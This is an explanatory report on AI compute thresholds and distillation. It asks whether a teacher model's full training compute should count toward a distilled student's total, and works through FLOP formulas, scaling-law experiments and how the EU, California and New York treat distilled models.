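# Counting a teacher model's full training compute toward its distilled students

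## What does it mean for a student model to inherit its teacher's training compute?

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply only to models that took a great deal of computation to train. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a model is legally presumed to be powerful or its developer has legal duties. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be very capable even though training it takes a tiny fraction of the operations that the teacher needed. A developer could therefore produce a strong model whose training compute is far below the threshold.

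One proposed remedy, which this report calls full inheritance, is to add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

### Counting operations

A language model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. That calculation, a forward pass, uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per token. So running a model costs roughly

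compute for running ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training needs a further step. The training software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then works backwards through the network to find how to nudge each parameter. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so each token of training costs as much as three forward passes:

compute for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

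The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It measures an amount of arithmetic, not a speed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the training formula and apply it to several unnamed models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

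Both formulas are approximations. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the factor of 2 in its experiments because the shortcut misses a noticeable share of the work in small models that handle long texts. The correction shrinks as models grow. A developer can also skip the formula and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission gets about 10^23 FLOP this way. It accepts either method as long as the provider believes the estimate is within 30%. An error of that size is tolerable because the thresholds are factors of ten apart. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which gives the view of a group of large AI companies, also allows both methods and recommends counting every operation equally,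 whatever its numerical precision.

### Why laws draw the line in FLOP

The European Union uses two training-compute thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission considers a model that generates language, images or video likely to be a general-purpose AI model, which brings duties such as documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California and New York each use a single threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027.

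Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but still uses it, partly because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

A developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. The research organisation Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, points out that developers roughly settle their compute before training begins, and that others can audit it afterwards and compare it between companies. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in the state's law, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, according to AGORA's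 archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A high threshold also leaves small developers alone, an advantage that Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) stress in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

All of this worked best when nearly all the compute behind a model went into one big training run. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for other things, including distillation.

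### Learning from logits and learning from text

In ordinary training, a model given the text "The capital of Australia is" is trained to predict the word that actually came next, "Canberra". Every other word counts as equally wrong, whether it is "Sydney" or "banana".

A teacher offers more than that. Its raw scores for all the possible next tokens, the logits, convert into probabilities: perhaps 90% for "Canberra", 7% for "Sydney" and next to nothing for "banana". In distillation through logits, the student learns to match the whole spread. At each position in the text, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

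loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for that token)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same expression, with 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others in place of the teacher's probabilities. Distillation may work because the teacher's relative probabilities for wrong answers carry useful information, though Busbridge and colleagues note that researchers have not reached a consensus.

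The other route is to train the student on text the teacher generates, such as answers, explanations or worked solutions. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's logits, so this works even when the teacher belongs to another company and is available only through a paid service. Epoch AI uses "knowledge distillation" only for training on logits and classes generated text as synthetic data, while *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes distillation as a larger model generating data for a new one. The wider sense is more useful for compute accounting because the student benefits from the teacher's training either way.

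Supplying logits for existing text also takes the teacher about the same compute per token as writing new text. The teacher needs only one forward pass to process a whole existing text, but one for each token it writes. In both cases the total is roughly 2 × the teacher's parameters × the number of tokens, in FLOP.

The compute needed to generate the student's training data can vary a good deal with how the developer selects and reuses the teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher writes 100 solutions and the developer keeps the best 10. The Commission considers that the compute for all 100 counts, since it was needed to find the 10, so each token the student sees takes ten times as much compute to generate. A developer can also save compute by storing the teacher's logits or text and reusing them instead of running the teacher again. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for phi-4, a Microsoft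 model that learned partly from OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example.

### The formula for one generation

Three amounts of compute therefore lie behind a distilled model. Own compute goes into updating the student's own parameters. Generation compute goes into running the teacher to produce the logits or text. Last comes the compute that trained the teacher in the first place. Full inheritance adds them all:

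student's total = own compute + generation compute + teacher's training compute

With the estimates from above, and assuming that the teacher runs once over each token the student trains on, this becomes

student's total ≈ (6 × student's parameters × student's tokens) + (2 × teacher's parameters × student's tokens) + (6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's tokens)

Busbridge and colleagues use nearly the same sum, but to plan a compute budget. They put a switch on each of the two teacher terms so that a developer can leave out compute that does not apply. The switch for teacher training is set to zero if the teacher already exists or the developer wants it for other purposes anyway, and to one if the developer must train a teacher just to make this one student. Full inheritance sets that switch to one for every student, regardless of why the teacher exists.

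An example with round numbers shows how much a student's compute total depends on whether it includes the teacher's training compute. The teacher has 400 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The student has 3 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens, each of which the teacher also processes once.

- Teacher's training compute: 6 × (4×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 FLOP
- Student's own compute: 6 × (3×10^9) × (1×10^12) = 1.8×10^22 FLOP
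- Generation compute: 2 × (4×10^11) × (1×10^12) = 8×10^23 FLOP

The student's total then depends on which of these a rule includes.

| What the total includes | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Own compute only | 1.8×10^22 | No |
| Own and generation compute | 8.2×10^23 | No |
| Own, generation and teacher's training compute (full inheritance) | 4.9×10^25 | Yes |

The student's total varies by a factor of about 2,700 depending on the counting method, even though its parameters and abilities stay the same. Only full inheritance puts the total above 10^25. The choice of method would make no difference for this student in California or New York, where the threshold is 10^26, because even the largest total is below that.

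In the example, generation compute (the middle row) is 44 times the student's own compute, even though the teacher only made forward passes. The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio is the teacher's parameters divided by three times the student's. Running any teacher more than three times the size of its student over the training text therefore takes more compute than training the student on it. Even with generation compute counted, the example student is at less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

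In the bottom row, the teacher's training makes up more than 98% of the total, and the student's own compute about 0.04%. Using a student ten times as large, on the same text, would raise the total only from 4.88×10^25 to 4.90×10^25. A 30% error in the teacher's figure would be 800 times the student's own compute. So under full inheritance, the total depends mostly on the teacher, and almost nothing the student's developer does will change it.

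That is intentional. Casper and colleagues, who want a developer's count to include the training of its teacher models, call the omission the "distillation loophole". Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer might use it by training a teacher above the threshold and selling only the student. In the example, the company would keep the 400-billion-parameter model to itself and sell a model whose own training took 1.8×10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Pistillo and Villalobos add that whether this works depends on how carefully regulators check for models that a company uses only in-house.

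### Inheriting a number or inheriting a status

Under status inheritance, a law regulates a student model whenever it regulates the teacher, without adding their training compute together. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a version in which a student falls under the rules whenever its teacher is above the threshold. New York had a status inheritance clause until its legislature removed it in March 2026.

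Both rules give the same result for the student in the example. Under one, the student takes on the status of its teacher, whose 4.8×10^25 FLOP is above 10^25. Under the other, the student's total is 4.9×10^25 FLOP, which is also above 10^25.

If the teacher's training compute exceeds the 10^25 threshold, the student's total always does too. The total includes all of the teacher's training compute, and adding the student's own compute and the generation compute can't reduce it. This is true however small the student is, however little text it trained on and however badly it turned out. Even a student trained on a single page of the teacher's output would inherit the full 4.8×10^25.

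The rules give different results when the teacher falls just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer had stopped training the 400-billion-parameter teacher after 4 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be 9.6×10^24 FLOP, and the EU would not presume it to be a systemic-risk model. Under status inheritance, the student would therefore inherit no systemic-risk status. Under full inheritance, adding the student's own and generation compute, 8.2×10^23 FLOP together, to the teacher's would give 1.04×10^25 FLOP, which puts the student above the threshold. The 3-billion-parameter student would then be subject to duties that do not apply to its teacher, a model more than a hundred times larger.

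With this student and a teacher of this size, full inheritance would push the student over 10^25 FLOP while the teacher stayed under it only if the teacher's training compute fell in a narrow band, between about 9.2×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The band widens with more distillation. If the student trained on 5 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, its own training compute and the compute used to generate those tokens would total 4.1×10^24 FLOP, and any such teacher above roughly 5.9×10^24 FLOP would push it over. Full inheritance can also pass the student's total to its own students, so a line of models can gradually reach a threshold that no single training run reached.

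The Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model on other criteria, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Status inheritance, taken literally, would extend that designation to the model's students. Full inheritance adds only the teacher's FLOP to the student's, so it would not extend the designation unless the sum reached the threshold.

The rules also require different information. The student's developer needs to know only whether the teacher is a regulated model to apply status inheritance, but needs a figure for the teacher's training compute to apply full inheritance. A rough figure is enough if the teacher is known to be above the threshold, since the result is the same at 2×10^25 as at 5×10^25. The developer needs a good estimate when the teacher is near the threshold, and those are the only cases in which full inheritance covers a student that status inheritance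 would miss.

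## Is the teacher's compute a fair measure of what the student can do?

Supporters of full inheritance can argue that it stops developers from evading a threshold and that it measures a student's capability more accurately. The first claim is fairly solid. The second depends on whether teachers trained with more compute produce better students. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they do up to a point, beyond which more teacher compute can make the student worse.

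### The case for counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a second way to escape a threshold through distillation, besides using an unreleased ("incognito") teacher. A developer can distil a teacher that is below the threshold into a student as good as a model above it. Status inheritance does not apply to this student, because its teacher is not regulated.

Their first remedy is for a distilled model to inherit its teacher's status, whether or not the developer releases the teacher. The second is to lower the compute threshold for distilled models by the factor that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to about ten. With a tenfold reduction, the EU threshold for a distilled model would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could apply this second remedy without knowing anything about the teacher's training.

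The factor of ten is uncertain, however, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings. Some of the distilled models they cite needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones to reach the same performance, a saving of only 2.5 times. For another, MiniMA, they cite a saving of 50 times. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure measures size, not compute.

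Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP, would also fail to cover the example student from the previous section. Training the student and generating its data took 8.2×10^23 FLOP in total, although training its teacher took 4.8×10^25. The student would have to train on about 1.2 trillion tokens, instead of 1 trillion, to reach the lower threshold.

Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count all the compute a developer puts into a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. That includes multiplications by zero, versions of the model that the developer tried and dropped, and the training of a teacher, which they consider "integral to the model's development and capabilities". If a rule exempts some activity, developers have a reason to move work into it. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines for creating such exemptions, since the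 Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without including the teacher.

Their principle is narrower than full inheritance, though. It covers what the developer does, buys or arranges through partners, and exempts open models that others give away. When a developer uses another company's closed model, Casper and colleagues discuss estimating the generation compute behind its queries, but they do not ask for a share of that model's training compute.

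Epoch AI finds that most policies count only the student's training run and ignore the teacher, even though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. It also notes that counts tend to omit the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

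Epoch AI does not recommend simply adding up all the training compute, because some FLOP improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though o1 also had more time to reason before answering. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed the score.

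Regulating the students of powerful teachers is justified if those students are often powerful too. Full inheritance requires a stronger assumption because it adds the teacher's FLOP to the student's one for one. That is a fair measure of capability only if a FLOP spent on the teacher adds about as much to the student's capability as a FLOP spent on the student itself.

### What the teacher's compute buys

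Busbridge and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In some runs they varied only the students. In others they varied only how they split a fixed amount of teacher compute between parameters and tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's logits, so that the teacher alone could explain any differences. They then measured each model's loss on ordinary text, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

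"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that a teacher's size and training text affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one teacher took more compute to train. If each student's compute total included all of its teacher's training compute, those equally good students would have different totals.

The teacher's loss also falls more and more slowly as compute rises. For a model trained in the ordinary way, it follows this pattern:

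loss = E + (A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a developer trains the same teacher on ten times as much text, its compute rises tenfold, but only the B term shrinks. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by less. All of this compute would count toward the student's total, including the part that barely improved the teacher.

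A better teacher can even produce a worse student. The formula for distillation has two parts:

student's loss = teacher's loss + shortfall in imitating the teacher

The shortfall shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more text. It grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match. At first the teacher's loss falls faster than the shortfall grows, so the student benefits. Eventually the shortfall grows faster, and further improvements in the teacher make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how much each model can learn, not only on their sizes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a student with a larger training budget may therefore do best with a different teacher.

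Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's own training was short enough and the teacher already existed or had some other use. With enough text, ordinary training always caught up. Whenever the budget included the teacher's training, ordinary training gave a better model of the same size.

That budget equals the student's total under full inheritance, so a distilled model with an inherited total of 10^25 FLOP should be weaker than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way with 10^25 FLOP. The inherited total therefore overstates what the student can do. Counting only the student's own compute understates it, at least when the student's training is short enough for distillation to help.

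The teacher's compute vastly overstates what small students can do. To use 4.9×10^25 FLOP in ordinary training, the 3-billion-parameter example student would need about 2,700 trillion tokens, 75 times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. Even with that much text, the A term in the formula would remain, because it depends only on the number of parameters. Going by these results, a better teacher can't remove it either.

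These experiments were small. Training the largest model for the longest run would take about 4×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Loss on web text is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### More teacher compute, worse student

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, looked at test scores as well as loss. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. Each student learned partly from the text and partly from its teacher's logits, in proportions tuned for each teacher. The baseline was an identical model trained without a teacher.

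The table compares each student's average gain on 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning with the total training compute it would have under full inheritance, calculated with the formulas from the previous section.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Student's total under full inheritance (FLOP) | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 5.1×10^20 | – |
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 7.1×10^20 | 1.3% |
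| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 1.2×10^21 | 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 2.8×10^21 | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3.7×10^21 | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 7.7×10^21 | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 1.6×10^22 | 2.8% |

Students' gains rise with total compute at first, but then the total quadruples while the gain shrinks by a third. The student with the highest total improved less than one whose total was under a fifth as large, and both had teachers of the same size. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher for longer improved the teacher itself but reduced how much its students gained from distillation.

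All the gains are also small compared with what the same compute could do in ordinary training. The baseline model averaged 40.1% on the tests, so a relative gain of 4.3% brings a student to about 41.8%. Lu and Liu also trained a model of the same size on 80 billion tokens without a teacher, using roughly 8×10^20 FLOP, and it averaged 41.9%. So the best teachers helped about as much as 60% more training text. The student of the largest, longest-trained teacher did slightly worse than the 80-billion-token model, but counting all of its teacher's training compute would make its total nearly twenty times as high.

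Lu and Liu's results also complicate the finding that only the teacher's loss matters. Loss predicted how well students handled text like their training data, but on other kinds of text, smaller teachers with higher losses sometimes produced better students than larger teachers with lower losses. So neither the teacher's compute nor its loss reliably predicts how good the student will be.

In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the reversal and then removed it by redesigning the student. Their students had about 0.4 billion parameters, and they measured loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The ordinary student reached 0.896 without a teacher and 0.871 with its best teacher, but its loss rose to 0.873 with the largest teacher, which had 3.9 billion parameters.

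The researchers then changed the student so that its final result for each token feeds into its processing of the next, which added about 3% to its parameters. Now the loss fell from 0.860 to 0.851 as the teachers grew, without rising again. These differences are small, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically significant. Still, how much a student gained from a large teacher depended on the student's design, which a FLOP total does not reflect. Another version of the student, which ran every token through its layers four times, reached 0.873 with no teacher, matching the ordinary student trained with the largest teacher.

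### Distilling skills into finished models

Developers also use distillation after pre-training to add skills such as mathematical reasoning. In one common method, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores each token.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, paired teachers and students of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 combinations. The teachers had first learned to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Large students gained a lot from large teachers. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% on new problems with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored highest with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8%, and fell to 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter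 one.

Bao and colleagues' formula for a student's best score therefore treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size. With that cap, the formula predicted the largest models' scores to within one percentage point. A company that hides a powerful teacher and sells a small student would be in the range where a bigger teacher helped least.

A student can also get worse while its compute total goes up. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, then distilled a slightly higher-scoring 7-billion-parameter model into it. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Distilling from the student's own earlier, weaker version had almost the same effect.

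Their explanation is that the larger teacher came from the same training recipe as that earlier version, so the student had nothing new to learn from it. A different 7-billion-parameter teacher, which had gone through further reinforcement learning, improved a student from the same family much more. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than a 4-billion-parameter teacher, even though the larger teacher was the stronger model.

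*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. It studied students that train on a teacher's written-out reasoning. Earlier work had kept only the problems that both a weaker and a stronger teacher could solve, which discards much of what the stronger teacher can offer, so this study used every problem each teacher solved. Some small students still learned more from the weaker teacher. But when the teachers' scores were far apart, the stronger teacher's students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's, mainly because they had more correct examples to learn from.

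This supports the worry about students of the very best models, but the support is limited because most of the results come from single runs on small test sets. In the same researchers' mathematics experiments, which included a 72-billion-parameter teacher, most students scored lower after distillation than before.

### Doing without a teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, made an early comparison between learning with and without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and another of the same size on about 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1's help. The second, distilled model scored 72.6% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for the first, and 57.2% on a programming test, compared with 40.2%. DeepSeek concluded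 that small models relying on reinforcement learning would need enormous computing power and might still not match distilled ones.

Later models trained with reinforcement learning did catch up with R1's 32-billion-parameter distilled student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares that student with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model. DAPO averaged 93.6% on a set of reasoning tests, and the distilled model averaged 91.4%. A third model, whose reinforcement learning probably used questions that were too easy, averaged only 85.1%, so the training recipe matters a great deal. When teacher and student were the same size, Bao and colleagues found that distilled students came within half a percentage point of models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

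If a teacher's full training compute counted toward its students, R1's student would have a higher compute total than DAPO, the other leading 32-billion-parameter model. But DAPO, which has no teacher, scored better.

### Every student ranks above its teacher

Full inheritance adds the student's own training compute to the teacher's, so a student always ranks above its teacher in compute, however much less capable it is.

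DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of several sizes, using the same 800,000 samples each time. The table gives the percentage of problems that R1 and its four Qwen students solved.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Difficult science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
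| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

If R1's full training compute counted toward its students, all four would have higher compute totals than R1, even though they score below it on every test. The smallest would also have a higher total than any model that a developer trained from scratch with slightly less compute than R1, however good that model was.

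The same goes for a student with a single narrow skill. If a company used R1 to train a small model that only sorts customers' emails by topic, that model would inherit as much compute as a student that writes software. It might fall outside the EU's systemic-risk rules because they cover only general-purpose models, but its compute total would not exempt it.

Counting the teacher's full compute ranks a student above its teacher, and sometimes that ranking is right. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, every student larger than its teacher outscored it. But because those students were larger, their own compute would already have put them ahead.

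Defenders of the rule can reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not rank them. Epoch AI makes this point about compute metrics in general, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute. If so, a total can be wrong by a factor of twenty and still be useful, provided the models that deserve a closer look end up above the threshold.

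R1's students provide some support for this reply. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the competition problems, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. A regulator who looked only at the student's own compute would have had little reason to expect that result. The experiments also don't rule out that dangerous skills pass easily from teacher to student, because they covered text prediction, mathematics, programming and general reasoning, not help with cyberattacks or weapons.

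However, the reply works just as well for status inheritance, which selects nearly the same students without adding up any compute. For the few extra students that full inheritance selects, the result depends on the exact sum, so the defenders can't also say that a roughly correct sum is enough.

Selecting too many models is also a problem. If R1 were above the EU's threshold, either rule would place the same duties on its 1.5-billion-parameter student as on its 32-billion-parameter one. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do, and tests would quickly show the difference between these two students. But tests can't give developers the advance notice that a compute threshold does.

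## Have any laws adopted the rule?

No law in the EU, New York or California counts a teacher's full training compute toward its students' totals. The European Commission considered distillation in 2025 and decided to leave out the teacher's training. New York enacted a form of status inheritance in December 2025 and repealed it three months later. All three jurisdictions count earlier training when a developer builds on an existing model's weights (its trained parameter values), so whether a law applies can depend on how a developer transfers a large model's abilities to a small one.

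### The EU's first draft

Recital 111, in the AI Act's preamble, describes the training compute counted toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold as covering activities meant to make a model more capable before it is deployed. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. So the compute used to generate text for a student counts. It is less clear whether the compute used to train the teacher does. If a company trains a large model only to distil it, that training is arguably intended to enhance the student. The argument is much weaker if the company also sells the teacher.

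The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, suggested a narrower reading in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* limited the total to activities that are part of training or are "directly feeding into" it, such as synthetic data generation. The consultation did not mention distillation.

Casper and colleagues read this draft as covering the training of teacher models. The wording allowed that reading, since a student's data depend on the teacher's training. But the same sentence excluded activities before the large pre-training run, and a teacher normally finishes training before its student starts. The AI Office's examples of excluded activities were all research, testing or tuning, and none was as substantial as training a teacher, so either reading was possible.

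The draft was clearer about reused weights. If a developer combined several models, or started from another model's parameters, the draft counted the compute used to train the original models. The draft also let providers estimate the compute behind synthetic data from other companies' models, because a provider may not know how many samples the other company generated and threw away.

### What the final guidelines count

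The European Commission decided against the rule in its final guidelines of July 2025. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would come close to full inheritance if there were no exceptions. One of the listed exceptions is "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

This exception applies even if the parent and student are the same model. Presumably the Commission wanted to avoid counting a model's training twice when it learns from its own outputs. Other exceptions cover reward model training and failed experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

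The compute used to generate a student's training text still counts, including for text the developer rejects, unless the text is publicly accessible. The Commission says it exempts public text because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. It gives no reason for exempting the training of teachers.

If a developer merges models, averages their weights or starts from an existing model, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model. An earlier model's training compute doesn't count if the developer used only its outputs.

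The 3-billion-parameter student from the first section, whose teacher has 400 billion parameters, shows how much this matters. The table compares the student's compute totals under the final guidelines for different ways of making it.

| How the developer makes the student | What counts besides its own compute | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it from scratch on publicly accessible teacher text | Nothing | 1.8×10^22 |
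| Trains it from scratch on private teacher text | Generation compute | 8.2×10^23 |
| Trains it from scratch on the best tenth of the teacher's private text | Generation compute, including rejected text | 8.0×10^24 |
| Cuts the teacher down to 3 billion parameters and trains the result on private teacher text | Generation compute and the teacher's training | 4.9×10^25 |

Only the student made from the teacher's own weights is above 10^25 FLOP. Its total is 60 times that of a student of the same size trained from scratch on the same text. A provider might argue that using 3 billion of the teacher's 400 billion parameters should add only a small share of the teacher's compute to the student's total, but the Commission gives no method for dividing it. Starting from a teacher's weights can also reduce the training a student needs, so the rule could lead developers to use more compute to stay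 below a compute threshold.

Heavy filtering can bring a distilled student close to the threshold even if the teacher's training compute isn't counted. Generating about 12.5 trillion tokens with this teacher takes 10^25 FLOP. If the developer keeps a tenth of them, the student crosses the threshold with only 1.25 trillion tokens of training text.

DeepSeek's distilled models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights and were trained on samples prepared using R1. Under the guidelines, a student's total would include the compute Alibaba used to train the Qwen weights, but not the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. The compute used to run R1 when preparing the samples would also count, provided the samples were not public.

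There is a reasonable case for treating weights and outputs differently. A model built from another model's weights starts from values set by the earlier training, whereas a teacher's training affects a student only through the data. In the previous section's experiments, a teacher's compute was also a poor guide to how good its students would be. But the same doubt applies to a small model cut from a very large one, which can't keep everything the large model learned, and the large model's full compute still counts toward it.

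The legal summary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) suggests that smaller variants of a model inherit its general-purpose status if the larger model met the test. This may hold for variants that reuse the larger model's weights or count as versions of the same model. It does not follow for a student trained separately on a larger model's outputs, because the guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

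The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could read Recital 111 more broadly. For now, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Commission says the list of exceptions may change as technology evolves, but in April 2026 its web page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text.

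### Do a teacher's logits count?

The Commission's rule on generation compute refers to synthetic data, which clearly includes text that a teacher model generates. The term less obviously includes the teacher's logits for existing text, and the guidelines do not mention logits.

The compute used to produce the teacher's logits probably counts toward the 10^25 threshold. It contributes to the student's capabilities, so it falls under the general rule, and the exception for distillation covers only the compute used to train the teacher.

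For the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, the Commission uses a narrower total. It counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", not everything that helped make the model capable. This seems to exclude the compute the teacher uses to generate training text beforehand. It might include the compute used to produce logits, since the student's training software uses them to calculate each update.

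*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but it gives the views of outside experts. It also bases its total on compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, including distillation from a teacher's logits but excluding the generation of reusable synthetic text. If the Commission understood the phrase the same way, the example student would have a total of 8.2×10^23 FLOP if it learned from logits, but 1.8×10^22 if it learned from text. Only the logit-trained student would exceed the lower threshold, even though the teacher did about the same amount of computation for both.

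Erben and colleagues separate the two because text can be used to train many models, while logits are tied to one training process. That is true when a teacher scores answers the student has just written. It is less convincing when a teacher processes a fixed collection of text, because a developer can store those logits and reuse them, at least for students with the same vocabulary. They themselves list distillation among the problems that need more work.

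A student trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still fall under the EU's rules. The European Commission treats the figure as an indication, and a model below it, such as a capable distilled student, could still count as a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. The AI Office had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which the example student would have exceeded on its own compute. The Commission raised it because some of the models used to set the lower figure were non-commercial research projects that it considered unrepresentative.

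### Reasons for leaving out the teacher's training

Since the Commission does not explain its exception for teachers, the expert study is the best guide to the likely reasons. The Commission took advice from the group that produced the study but did not follow all of the group's recommendations.

Erben and colleagues describe the same three amounts of compute as full inheritance, but for synthetic text they would normally count only the student's own compute. They argue that even with complete records, nobody could say how much of a teacher's training compute turned into better data for the student. They also see generated text as a separate product that a company can store, sell or use for several models, much like a data set that people wrote.

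Researchers built the UltraFeedback data set with 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. Under full inheritance, the training compute of all 17 would count toward any model trained on UltraFeedback, even if most contributed only a small share of the answers.

This objection is strong against treating the sum as a measure of capability, but weaker against the claim that regulators need to prevent evasion. A company that trains one enormous teacher in order to sell its student knows which model it used and how much compute the training took, so it does not have to divide credit among 17 models.

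Erben and colleagues would count the other model's training only when two models train together and each improves the other. Their example is a pair of models in which one produces fake images and the other learns to detect them. By the same logic, a teacher's training would count if the teacher keeps learning from its student, but not if the teacher stays unchanged during distillation, as an ordinary teacher does. The Commission's exception does not distinguish between these two kinds of teacher.

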